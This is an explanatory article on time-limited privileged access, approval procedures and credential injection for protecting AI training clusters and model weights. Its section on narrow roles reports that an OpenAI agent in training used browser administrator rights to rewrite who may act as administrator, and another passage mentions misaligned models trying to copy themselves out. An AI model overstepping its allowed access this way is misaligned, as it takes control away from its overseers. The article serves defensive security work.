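# Temporary privileged access to AI training systems without revealing credentials

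## What privileged access to a training cluster is, and what it puts at risk

Privileged access to a computer system is permission to administer it, or to read material on it that ordinary users cannot reach. Companies that train large AI models have to give some people this access to the training machines, because someone has to fix the machines when they break. Many organisations now grant it for a few hours at a time, after someone approves a request, instead of leaving it on permanently. A program called a session broker connects the person to the machine, logs in for them and records the session, so they never see the password or key.

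Time limits on access are less effective than usual for AI training systems, because the most valuable things on the machines are files. An engineer who copies the files at five o'clock still has the copy after the organisation ends their permission at six.

### Inside a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of servers working on one computation. Each server, or node, holds several accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors) that do the arithmetic. A fast internal network connects the nodes so that the accelerators can exchange results during training. Researchers usually submit a job to a program called the scheduler instead of starting it on a node by hand. They specify how many nodes the job needs, and the scheduler starts it when enough are free.

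Training a large model takes weeks or months, and hardware fails in that time, so the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. A checkpoint mainly contains the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Other storage holds the training data, the code and the logs, which record errors, measurements, settings and sometimes samples of the training data. A key store holds the passwords, tokens and encryption keys that people and jobs use to reach everything else.

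Most researchers can submit jobs and read their own results without administrator access, but repairing a node requires it. When an accelerator starts returning errors, an engineer takes the node out of the scheduler's pool, logs in as administrator, reads the hardware records, resets the chip or reinstalls its driver, tests it and puts the node back. An administrator on a node can usually read whatever a job on that node can read, including any storage connected to it.

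An engineer needs deeper access to diagnose a stalled run. One unresponsive process can leave thousands of accelerators idle, and finding it means inspecting live processes on several nodes while the weights and a batch of training data are in memory. Moving a checkpoint between storage systems exposes the weights even more directly, because the engineer has to copy them, possibly with the same commands a thief would use to copy them elsewhere.

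### Secrets and protected assets

A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves identity to a system. The cluster's secrets are its credentials and cryptographic keys. Its weights, data and logs are a separate category called protected assets. A control that protects secrets may do nothing to protect these assets.

With credential injection, the session broker itself presents the password to the target machine, so the operator (the person using the access, or an AI agent acting for them) never holds a credential that could be reused later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Insider Threats*, an opinion piece, advises organisations to change every login key and password a departing employee could reach, in every environment. There is far less to change if the operator never received one. But hiding the password does not limit what the operator can do while the session is open. If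 the session has permission to read the checkpoint store, the operator can read it.

The two categories also differ in what an organisation can do after a loss. It can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it cannot undo the theft of weights. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) from a finished model. Those models are old now, but this difference in cost is the reason to steal weights. Encryption keys are secrets too, but replacing a leaked key does not protect an encrypted copy of the weights that someone already has, because the old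 key still decrypts it.

A small loss can also be damaging. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. This knowledge is found in code, documents and conversations, and some of it fits on a screen. An operator who opens a configuration file to debug a run may learn a training method by reading it, without taking a copy.

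### Standing access, just-in-time access and least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that each person should have only the rights their work requires. RAND lists it among the measures for its lowest security level, alongside password rules and multifactor authentication, so it is a minimum requirement for any serious scheme. People usually apply it to what someone can reach, but it applies equally to how long they have access.

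Standing access is privileged access that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. Just-in-time access lasts only as long as a grant, which is one approval for a named operator, a named resource and a stated period. If an engineer needs administrator rights for about four hours a month, standing access keeps those rights on the engineer's account for all 730 hours, while just-in-time access limits them to about four hours, or about half of one per cent of the month.

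That figure slightly overstates the scheme's benefit. A short grant can still be far too broad. An hour of control over the whole checkpoint store is more dangerous than a month of permission to restart one job. A time limit also does not reduce the number of people who can request access. If five hundred engineers can each get a grant in a few minutes with no real scrutiny, the organisation is not much better off than if they all had standing access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how small the group should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to reach them falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

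### What a time limit does about three threats

FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI*, a commentary on insider risk, discusses attackers with stolen credentials, negligent users and malicious insiders together. In each case, someone uses access that the organisation granted. A time limit on access helps a lot against stolen credentials, somewhat against negligence, and very little against a malicious insider.

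Outsiders often get in through a staff account because it is easier than breaking the system. According to RAND, the attackers who breached LastPass, a password-storage company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged exposed credentials and social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) feasible even for the least capable attackers. A thief who steals an account with standing access is an administrator at once, while one who steals an account with just-in-time access has only an ordinary account, and must either wait for the real owner to obtain a grant or file a request and hope that someone approves it. A patient thief may manage either, but both take time, and the organisation may notice a request that the real owner never made.

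With a careless employee, a time limit mostly helps by ending access that is no longer needed, such as a session left open overnight or rights kept from a project that ended last year. If the credential also expires with the grant, a token pasted into a shared notebook soon stops working. A time limit does little to prevent mistakes made while access is valid, because an engineer needs only a few seconds to delete the wrong checkpoint or copy a log to a folder that outsiders can read. The scope of the grant matters more than its length for these mistakes. In its 2026 guide to insider threats, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends controlling and tracking access to limit accidental as well as deliberate harm, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*.

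The hard case is a malicious insider with a valid reason to request access. The node is broken, the engineer is on call, and the approver is right to grant the request given what they can see. If the grant lasts two hours, the engineer has more than enough time to copy two terabytes, which takes under half an hour over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second. Shortening the grant to one hour would inconvenience honest engineers and still leave enough time for the theft. Time-limited grants do create a record of who requested access, the reason they gave, and when access began and ended. A theft spread over months would therefore need many requests, and investigators would have fewer hours to search. Preventing the copy takes different controls, such as a cap on the data that can leave per second, or a weight enclave (an isolated network holding the weights and only the systems that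 must read them).

Thiergart and others who work on security for AI laboratories also count an AI model as an insider threat if it is misaligned or compromised and tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences against such models overlap substantially with those against hostile states, though the draft contains nothing specific to misaligned models yet.

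### RAND's five security levels

How much protection an organisation needs depends on which attackers it expects. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker a system at that level should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's descriptions of these attackers, which include a rough team size, duration and budget for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
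|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
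| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. To decide where a measure belonged, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed a defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. The scores are rounded summaries of opinion, and RAND offers the levels as a benchmark, not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels of security. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

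For temporary access, the important boundary is between RAND's security levels SL2 and SL3. SL2 explicitly excludes insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 includes them. It also requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying. If a company hides its passwords and limits access grants to two hours but does nothing else about insiders, it has mostly improved its defences against the attackers SL2 covers.

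SL3 appears to be within reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls that an organisation can introduce in stages over six to twelve months. SL5 is much further off for training. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve it at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) now argues that organisations can build SL5 facilities with proven technology, but only for inference (running a finished model). The design relies on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and fixed software would hardly be workable for a training cluster whose code changes every day.

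### The SL5 draft standard

The document by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to specify SL5 for training as well. It is a preliminary, non-binding draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that draws on security engineers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. On the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research, according to the group's undated web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

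The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. An overlay leaves the catalogue's text unchanged and adds guidance and specific values for one setting. NIST (2026) has been planning its own AI overlays, including one for AI developers, and these are separate from the Task Force's work.

Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that a laboratory has to begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings, influencing chip designs and setting up a staff vetting programme. They cover more assets than RAND's 2024 report did, including research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as the weights. They offer much less on everyday access. The access-control chapter contains four controls, one requiring two authorised people to approve certain privileged actions and three governing the flow of information,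 mainly by screening external data. It has no entry for least privilege or time-limited grants. Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories to take most such controls from existing high-security baselines, which they plan to map to SL5 in later versions.

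## Approving a request and setting its time limit

The SL5 draft covers little about everyday access, so an organisation has to design much of the procedure itself. It sorts its resources by sensitivity and defines narrow roles for each one. An operator then requests a role and gives a reason. Once someone has checked and approved the request, the access starts and expires after a fixed period, unless the organisation renews it or revokes it early. More scrutiny makes most of these steps slower, and a procedure strict enough for the checkpoint store would be far too slow for repairing a broken node.

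### Sorting resources and defining roles

An organisation can sort resources by what a dishonest operator could do with each one in an afternoon, and whether the damage could be undone. Checkpoints are more sensitive than nodes because an engineer can reinstall a wiped node, but nobody can recall a copied checkpoint. Logs that contain samples of the training data are therefore closer in sensitivity to the checkpoint store than to the nodes, even though engineers read logs all day. The approval service belongs in the most sensitive class, because anyone who can edit its rules can give themselves access to everything else.

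A role is a named set of permissions. "Cluster administrator" is a broad role, and engineers tend to ask for it because it always works. A narrow role covers one kind of task on one resource. Here is an invented policy for the repair, diagnosis and copying work described earlier, and for the approval service itself:

| Resource | Narrow role | Approval | Longest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node outside the scheduler's pool, with storage disconnected | Reset, reinstall and test that node | Automatic, if an open repair ticket names the node | 4 hours |
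| Live processes of a training run | Inspect processes on named nodes | One approver | 2 hours |
| Checkpoint store | Start a copy of one checkpoint between two named stores | Two approvers | 1 hour |
| Approval service | Make one specified rule change | Two approvers, neither from the team that runs the service | Until the change is complete |

Automatic approval is reasonable in the first row only because the organisation has disconnected the storage, so an administrator on that node has no weights to read. Changing the resource in this way often takes less effort than scrutinising the person.

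Narrow roles also have drawbacks. If an organisation defines two hundred of them, an engineer working at two in the morning will not find the right one and will ask for a broad one instead. Narrow roles can also be dangerous in combination. Permission to read a checkpoint and permission to open a new network route may each look harmless to the person approving it, but together they are enough to steal the checkpoint. The checking software should therefore evaluate each new request together with the permissions the operator already holds.

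Programs should have narrow roles, just as people should. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on how its agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face describes an agent in training that had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, and used them to rewrite the files that determine who may act as administrator. The agent didn't need anyone's approval because the browser already had standing access, which it should never have been given.

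### Making and checking a request

A request should name the operator, the resource, the role, the period and the reason. The reason is weak evidence of good intent, since an intruder can write "node 412 is returning memory errors" as easily as an engineer can. It is more useful afterwards, when a reviewer can compare it with the record of what the operator did.

Linking the request to a repair ticket or an alert lets software check the reason for it. The software can confirm that the ticket exists and names the same node as the request, that the operator is on call, and that the request comes from a company device. An organisation can reject requests that fail these tests before a person sees them. However, a new kind of failure may have no ticket yet, and if engineers can open their own tickets, an intruder with an engineer's account can open one too. A ticket that monitoring software created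 after detecting a hardware fault is harder to fake.

Who approves a request matters more than the request form. The operator's manager knows whether the work is genuine but also wants it finished. The resource's owner understands what could go wrong with it. Someone from the security team has no stake in the deadline but may not be able to tell whether a stalled run requires access to live memory. A colleague on call can answer in a minute but may expect the same favour in return. For a sensitive resource, it makes sense to have requests approved by both someone who understands the work and someone who has no interest in finishing it quickly.

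### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager, which sends each request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Policies vary in strictness, and storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval, meaning at least two authorised people must consent. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period, and users return to their ordinary rights unless someone renews the grant. OpenAI did not publish how long grants last, how many approvers there are or how often they refuse requests.

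The service also used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help users find the right role. When a user searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that would give access to it, so that people would stop relying on broad, generic ones. A person checked the suggestion at the first request and, where policy required it, again at the multi-party step. GPT-4 is long out of date, but having a model suggest roles while people make the decision still seems sensible. One risk is that approvers get used to the suggestions being good and stop checking them carefully.

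OpenAI applied a similar rule to the underlying infrastructure, which its staff defined in code. Merging a change into the version that ran the systems required multi-party approval. Software then enforced the approved code by comparing it with the running configuration, usually several times a day. This prevents people from bypassing an approval service by changing permissions directly.

OpenAI (2025) still linked to this account in its February 2025 progress report for the Paris AI summit, but its newer statements are less specific about approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* limits interface access to unreleased model parameters to authorised personnel, with regular reviews, rate limits and monitoring. It says only that the company "may" monitor and log the provisioning of access, although an investigator would badly need those logs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI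 announced that it was "further controlling access to model weights", which could mean fewer people, shorter grants, more approvers or something else. Its technical report is clearer about monitoring, and in it OpenAI promises a common baseline across research environments that includes identity and access management.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out the same principle. Building a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. The first line of defence is to give access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. This applies to buildings as well as software. The paper also describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access and how they use it, looking for anomalies and for access it can remove. Because approvers see one request at a time, such a team can catch patterns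 they miss, such as an engineer renewing the same grant every day for a month.

### Requiring two people

The two-person rule in the SL5 draft is control AC-3(2), dual authorization, from the NIST catalogue. The organisation chooses which commands the rule covers, and Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them.

AC-3(2) is stricter than multi-party approval of a grant if the organisation applies it to individual commands. When two people approve a grant that lets an engineer use the checkpoint store for an hour, the engineer then works alone and could make a copy that the approvers never agreed to. Requiring two people to approve each command, including which checkpoint is copied and where, prevents this. But it would make debugging intolerable, because an engineer may type hundreds of commands while looking for a fault. A reasonable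 compromise is to approve the grant for ordinary work and require fresh approval during the session for the few commands that export, decrypt or delete weights.

Thiergart and colleagues allow two kinds of technical enforcement. One is a workflow, in which software withholds permission until it has recorded both approvals. It is flexible, but anyone who controls the software can fake an approval. The other is cryptographic split knowledge. In its simplest form, the organisation takes a key *k*, generates a random string *r* of the same length, and gives one custodian *r* and the other *k* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ compares the two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Either piece alone is indistinguishable from random noise, but combining them gives *r* ⊕ (*k* ⊕ *r*) = *k*. A workflow administrator cannot fake the missing piece. The custodians should combine their pieces inside a protected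 hardware device, not on a laptop, because doing so creates a complete copy of the key.

Two approvals also give little protection if one intruder controls both approvers' accounts. Google DeepMind requires multifactor methods such as physical security keys, which make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password alone. It also helps to show approvers the details of the request on a separate device, because malware on their usual machine could display a harmless request while submitting a dangerous one.

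### Five levels of staff sensitivity

An approver can judge whether the work makes sense but usually cannot judge whether the person is trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues handle trustworthiness separately, by assigning every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. The organisation reviews each position's level every year and whenever the position's duties change significantly.

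| Level | What the draft specifies |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access; standard confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same agreement and the same kind of monitoring as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds travel notification, acknowledgement of dual authorization, and verified interviews with the person and their references |
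| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; adds custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving the job and intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months |

Everyone completes a background disclosure modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from monitoring triggers a new check. Every dual authorization for an operation on the weights must include at least one SenL-5 custodian, so an organisation needs enough custodians to cover nights, holidays and illness. This conflicts with the aim of keeping the number of people near the weights small.

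Rescreening is too infrequent to help an approver much with any single request. Someone who takes five grants a month will use 65 between one SenL-5 screening and the next. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies cannot vet people as thoroughly as governments can, and consider two-person approval especially important for that reason.

The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated its draft in June. The task force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a working copy of the revised control, offers two routes for vetting. A laboratory can use the sensitivity levels on its own, or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff under its own rules. The partnership would give stronger assurance but might need new legal authority. It could also change the vetting timetable. Under the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria*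 (2026), contractors with national security positions no longer undergo periodic reinvestigation but submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

### Starting, ending and renewing a grant

The time limit can start when the last approver agrees or when the operator activates the access. Starting at approval is simpler, but an engineer waiting for a spare part loses some of the approved time and will request a longer limit next time. Starting at activation wastes less time, but if unused approvals don't expire after an hour or two, they accumulate, and anyone with the right account can activate them a month later.

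Privileged access should last only as long as the operator's work takes, even if the job runs longer. A checkpoint copy may run overnight, but the engineer needs only a few minutes to start it, and a service account with permission for that one transfer can finish it. Similarly, a three-month training run does not justify giving anyone three months of privileged access.

At the end of the period, the approval service removes the role. An open session may continue unless the session broker also closes it. Any changes the operator made also remain. An administrator can create a second account in a few seconds, or edit the list of administrators as OpenAI's agent did, and turn four hours of access into permanent access. Restoring the approved configuration at expiry removes most such changes. Reinstalling a node before it returns to the pool is safer still and takes little effort.

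Renewal should make the operator explain what remains to be done. If the operator can keep renewing a grant with one click, the organisation has in effect recreated standing access. Requiring the full procedure every two hours is also a mistake, because an engineer halfway through a delicate repair may rush it or leave the system in a bad state. Allowing one short extension, approved by one person, before requiring a completely new request seems about right for most work. Access should be revoked readily, because wrongly revoking a grant usually delays work by only an hour or two, while wrongly continuing one may let someone steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want signs of insider risk to trigger protective steps that include suspending access.

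### What the time limit saves, in numbers

If sixty staff have standing administrator rights, they hold 60 × 720 = 43,200 person-hours of privileged access over a 30-day month. If each person instead receives five four-hour grants that month, the total falls to 60 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 person-hours, or 2.8 per cent of the original.

The 2.8 per cent figure is right for an attacker who buys a stolen password and tries it once at a random moment, because the account has privileged access for 20 of the month's 720 hours. An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop can wait for the next grant. If the engineer's five grants are evenly spaced, one starts every six days, so the wait is about three days on average and never more than six. That delay barely affects a cybercrime group that has set aside several months for the operation. The grant then gives the intruder four hours, which is ample time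 to copy the weights.

An intruder on a machine that many administrators pass through may not have to wait for a grant to open. If all 1,200 hours of granted access fall within 22 eight-hour working days, an average of almost seven grants are open during working hours.

The new procedure also creates work. Sixty people with five grants each file 300 requests a month. If each request needs two approvers, they must give 600 approvals a month, or about 27 per working day. A proper check takes ten minutes, which adds up to four and a half hours of skilled time every day. A busy team is likely to drift toward thirty-second checks, which would take about fourteen minutes a day.

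### Routine approval, collusion and long grants

Approval times drift towards thirty seconds because of approval fatigue. Nearly all requests are honest, so an approver who reads each one carefully learns that reading makes no difference. Eventually the approver starts approving requests without reading them, and an intruder's request gets approved too. A second approver may make this worse if each assumes that the other has checked the request.

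Approvers will probably review requests more carefully if they receive fewer of them. Telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help for long. Suppose 240 of the 300 monthly requests are for node repairs, and the organisation approves those automatically when they match a hardware alert, as in the invented policy above. The other 60 requests need 120 approvals, or five to six per working day, which is few enough for approvers to read each request. Node repairs no longer get a human check before approval, but that check was probably cursory anyway, and the organisation can review a random sample afterwards.

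The approval screen can help by showing what is unusual about a request, such as a first request for this store, a role broader than colleagues use for the same task, or an operator who is on holiday. It also helps to have one approver confirm that the work is needed and the other confirm that the role is the narrowest that will do it. The security team can also test approvers by occasionally filing requests they ought to refuse.

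Dual authorization fails if both approvers collude, even when they are alert and careful. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not always work together. Drawing approvers at random is stronger than publishing a rota, because two accomplices can wait for a week when the rota puts them on the same shift. If two of twelve approvers are corrupt, a requester who can choose approvers will pick those two every time, while a random draw will pick them once in 66 requests on average. The requester could keep withdrawing and refiling until the draw selects both accomplices, so the first draw should stand for every later request for the same work, and someone should investigate repeated withdrawals.

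A randomly selected approver may come from another team and not understand the repair. The organisation can reserve one approver's place for someone who does and choose the other approver at random from a wider pool. Neither approver should report to the requester, because a junior employee is a weak check on their own manager.

Slow approvals often lead to long grants. If approval takes forty minutes, an engineer will sensibly ask for a whole day in case the work overruns. In the example with sixty staff, moving from 4-hour to 24-hour grants raises the monthly total from 1,200 to 7,200 person-hours, which is 16.7 per cent of the original standing access. The organisation can base the default length on past sessions of the same kind and end the grant when the engineer closes the ticket. It should also make approval faster, because combining a strict maximum with a slow queue mostly leads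 people to look for ways round both.

### Emergency access

An approval service can fail along with the systems it controls. Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is a way to bypass normal approval that the organisation sets up in advance.

The usual design is a sealed administrator account that does not depend on the normal login service. The organisation keeps the account's password or security key in a tamper-evident envelope, in a safe that takes two people to open. Any login alerts people outside the team using the account. Afterwards, a reviewer who took no part in the emergency compares the recorded actions with the stated problem. The team then replaces the credential and seals the new one. Replacement is essential because this is the only route on which the operator sees the password. The broken seal also shows that someone has opened the envelope, which matters because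 an outage serious enough to need the account may also stop the alarm from reaching anyone.

Normal access failed at Facebook, now called Meta, during an outage on October 4, 2021. According to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), published the next day, an engineer issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the backbone, the fibre network that links the company's data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. An automated tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

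The failure then spread to the company's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses. They were programmed to withdraw from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres, and all of them did so at once. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Without DNS, many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate also stopped working.

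Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main network is down, was down too. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where its own security slowed them again. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure procedures that let people in and allowed them to work on the machines took extra time. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022).

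Facebook concluded that much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That judgement looks even safer for a training cluster, which doesn't have millions of users waiting for their messages. If an accelerator costs an invented $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 of them idle for six hours wastes $120,000, a small sum next to the tens of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model. An emergency account should therefore be able to restore the network, the scheduler and the approval service, but not to read checkpoints. Once approval works again, anyone who needs the weights can request access in the normal way.

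One person should be able to halt a job that seems dangerous without asking anybody, even at an organisation where reading the same job's weights takes two approvals. A false alarm wastes only some computing time. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave staff who respond to its most severe alerts the option of ending the experiment, and it is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

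Emergency routes also need rehearsal. Facebook had for years run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it credited them with the smooth restart once the backbone was back. But it had never simulated the loss of the backbone itself. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a newer drill for a data centre losing power without warning. A training organisation could run a smaller version by switching off the approval service and the login service behind it, then timing how long two people take to open the safe, log in and restore both services. The drill should include the out-of-band connection, in case it depends on the same login service.

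## Opening a session without revealing the credential

An approved grant gives an operator permission to use a machine, but the machine still requires a password, key or certificate at login. Many organisations keep these in a vault, a service that stores or creates credentials, releases them according to policy and logs each release. They then have to decide how a credential gets from the vault to the machine and whether the operator handles it.

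### Checkout, brokering and injection

In a checkout, the operator asks the vault for a stored password, types it at the login prompt and checks it back in when the work is done. The operator has seen the password and may have written it down, so the vault has to change it afterwards. BeyondTrust's remote administration software includes a vault that can do this automatically. The company's *Enable and configure Vault for credential injection* also describes a setting that stops two people from checking out the same password at once. This helps investigators, because the machine's own log may not show who did what when two people use a shared account at the same time.

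Organisations often use HashiCorp's session broker, Boundary, with its vault, Vault. In what HashiCorp calls credential brokering, Boundary fetches a credential from Vault and gives it to the operator, who enters it at the login prompt. The name misleadingly suggests that the credential stays with the broker. A helper program can enter the credential for operators, so it may never appear on screen, but HashiCorp acknowledges in *Credential management* that they still handle it. It passes through their computer, where they or malware could save it, so a company that uses brokering should not tell its auditors that nobody sees the passwords.

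With credential injection, Boundary gives the credential to a proxy called a worker, which carries the session and logs in for the operator. HashiCorp's *Dynamic credentials* recommends this design over the others, but HashiCorp offers it only in the hosted and Enterprise versions of Boundary.

A static credential, such as a stored password, exists before the session and still works after it. The vault creates a dynamic credential for a single session or job, after which the credential expires or the vault revokes it.

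| Design | Who receives the credential | What the operator could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Operator | A password that works until the vault changes it |
| Brokering, static credential | Operator | A password that works until the vault changes it |
| Brokering, dynamic credential | Operator | A credential that works until it expires or the vault revokes it |
| Injection | Session broker | No credential for the target machine |

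A product may support several of these designs at once. BeyondTrust has one role that lets a user inject a credential and another that also lets the user check it out. If an organisation turns on injection but leaves everyone with the second role, users can still obtain the credential, and injection does little more than make logging in more convenient.

### One injected session, step by step

Suppose an engineer has a grant to inspect a stalled training process on node 412. The engineer will use SSH (Secure Shell), the standard protocol for opening a command line on another machine. In Boundary, a controller allows or refuses the session, and workers carry the traffic.

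Vault acts as a certificate authority, holding a signing key that the nodes trust. An SSH certificate contains a public key, the usernames it is valid for and an expiry time, all signed by the authority. Before any session opens, administrators install the authority's public key on every node, so a node can check a certificate without keeping a list of engineers. They also give Boundary a token that lets it make requests to Vault.

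The session then opens as follows:

1. The engineer logs in to Boundary, usually through the company's login service, and receives a token that identifies them in later requests.
2. The engineer's program asks the controller for a session on node 412. The controller checks the engineer's permissions and creates a session with an expiry time and a limit on the number of connections.
3. The controller asks Vault for an SSH credential. Vault generates a new key pair, signs it and returns the private key with the certificate. Alternatively, the controller can generate the pair and send it to Vault to sign.
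4. The engineer's program connects to the worker that the controller has assigned. The controller gives the worker the private key and the certificate.
5. The worker connects to node 412 and presents the certificate. The node checks the signature, the username and the expiry time, and the worker proves that it holds the private key by signing data unique to this connection.
6. The node opens a command line. The worker relays what the engineer types and what the node returns.

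The private key never reaches the engineer's laptop. If the engineer opens another connection, Vault issues a new certificate for it, according to HashiCorp's *Vault integration*.

Two credentials in this arrangement last much longer than the session. One is the token from the first step. In the hosted version of Boundary, it lasts seven days, and HashiCorp does not let customers change that. Someone who steals the token can therefore act as the engineer for up to seven days, but can reach the training nodes only while the engineer has a grant. Requiring a tap on a physical security key before each session would make a stolen token much less useful.

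Boundary also holds its own token for Vault, which it can keep renewing indefinitely, so the program has standing access. One token can open every Vault path that administrators have listed in a credential store, Boundary's name for a group of credentials it can request. An intruder who takes over Boundary's controller can request any of those credentials. HashiCorp recommends least privilege for these tokens, for example by using separate stores for databases and computing machines. A training organisation should at least use separate credential stores for node repair and checkpoint storage.

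HashiCorp also promotes using Boundary and Vault together to replace manual approvals with narrow permissions set up in advance. That suits routine node repairs, but access to the weights still needs the approvals described in the previous section.

### Teleport's short-lived certificates

Teleport, a session broker with an open-source edition, issues the operator a certificate at login instead of storing passwords. The operator's computer keeps the certificate and its private key and uses them to connect through Teleport's proxy, so Teleport does not hide the credential from the operator. In Teleport's published sample role, certificates last up to eight hours.

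An operator can copy this certificate, and so can malware on the operator's computer. Teleport relies on expiry and optional restrictions to limit the damage. A role can require a company device or a fresh multifactor check for every session. The paid edition can also tie a certificate to the network address the operator logged in from, but this is off by default. With all these restrictions on, a thief would have to work from the victim's network and pass the other checks.

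For SSH, injection protects slightly better against a stolen laptop than Teleport with a fresh check for each session, because the laptop holds no credential for the node. Teleport covers more kinds of system, though. Both depend on a signing key that can grant access to every node, so protecting that key matters more than hiding the certificate from engineers.

### Leases, rotation and revocation

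Some equipment accepts only a static password. A vault can inject the password and replace it regularly, which is called rotation. If the vault rotates a password every 30 days and someone steals it at a random moment, the stolen copy works for 15 days on average. If the vault rotates the password after every session, a copy stolen during a session works only until that session ends.

Vault attaches a lease to each dynamic credential. The lease records how long the credential is valid and whether its holder can renew it. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that renewal time counts from the moment of renewal, not from the end of the old lease. If a program receives a credential with a one-hour lease at 12:00 and renews it for another hour at 12:50, the credential expires at 13:50. The part of Vault that manages the credential may allow less time than the program requests, so programs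 need to read the expiry time that Vault returns.

If a grant ends at 13:00, the same renewal would keep the credential valid for 50 minutes after that. Vault has no information about the grant unless someone connects it to the approval service, which should either cap renewals or revoke the lease at 13:00.

Vault revokes an Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key by immediately deleting it from the customer's account. An administrator can also revoke a group of leases with one command, which is useful during a break-in. Revoking a Vault token revokes every lease created with it. But the static passwords in Vault's key-value store have no leases, so if one leaks, someone has to change it on the machine that accepts it.

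SSH certificates are harder to revoke because they do not correspond to an account that Vault can delete. A node accepts a valid certificate until it expires, unless the certificate is on the node's revocation list. Linux Identity warns that these lists take time to reach every server. Issuing certificates that expire quickly is easier. With injection, the worker uses the certificate almost immediately, so a lifetime of five minutes is plenty.

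Revocation can also fail without anyone noticing, for example if the target is offline when the vault tries to delete an account. Deckhouse's *Lease, renewal, and revoke* describes this problem in Stronghold, a product similar to Vault. An administrator can force the revocation, but Stronghold then deletes its own record of the lease and ignores errors from the target. The credential may still work, and the administrator has to remove it by hand. An empty list of leases is weak evidence that access has ended, so the organisation should also check the accounts on the target.

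### Databases, Kubernetes and cloud storage

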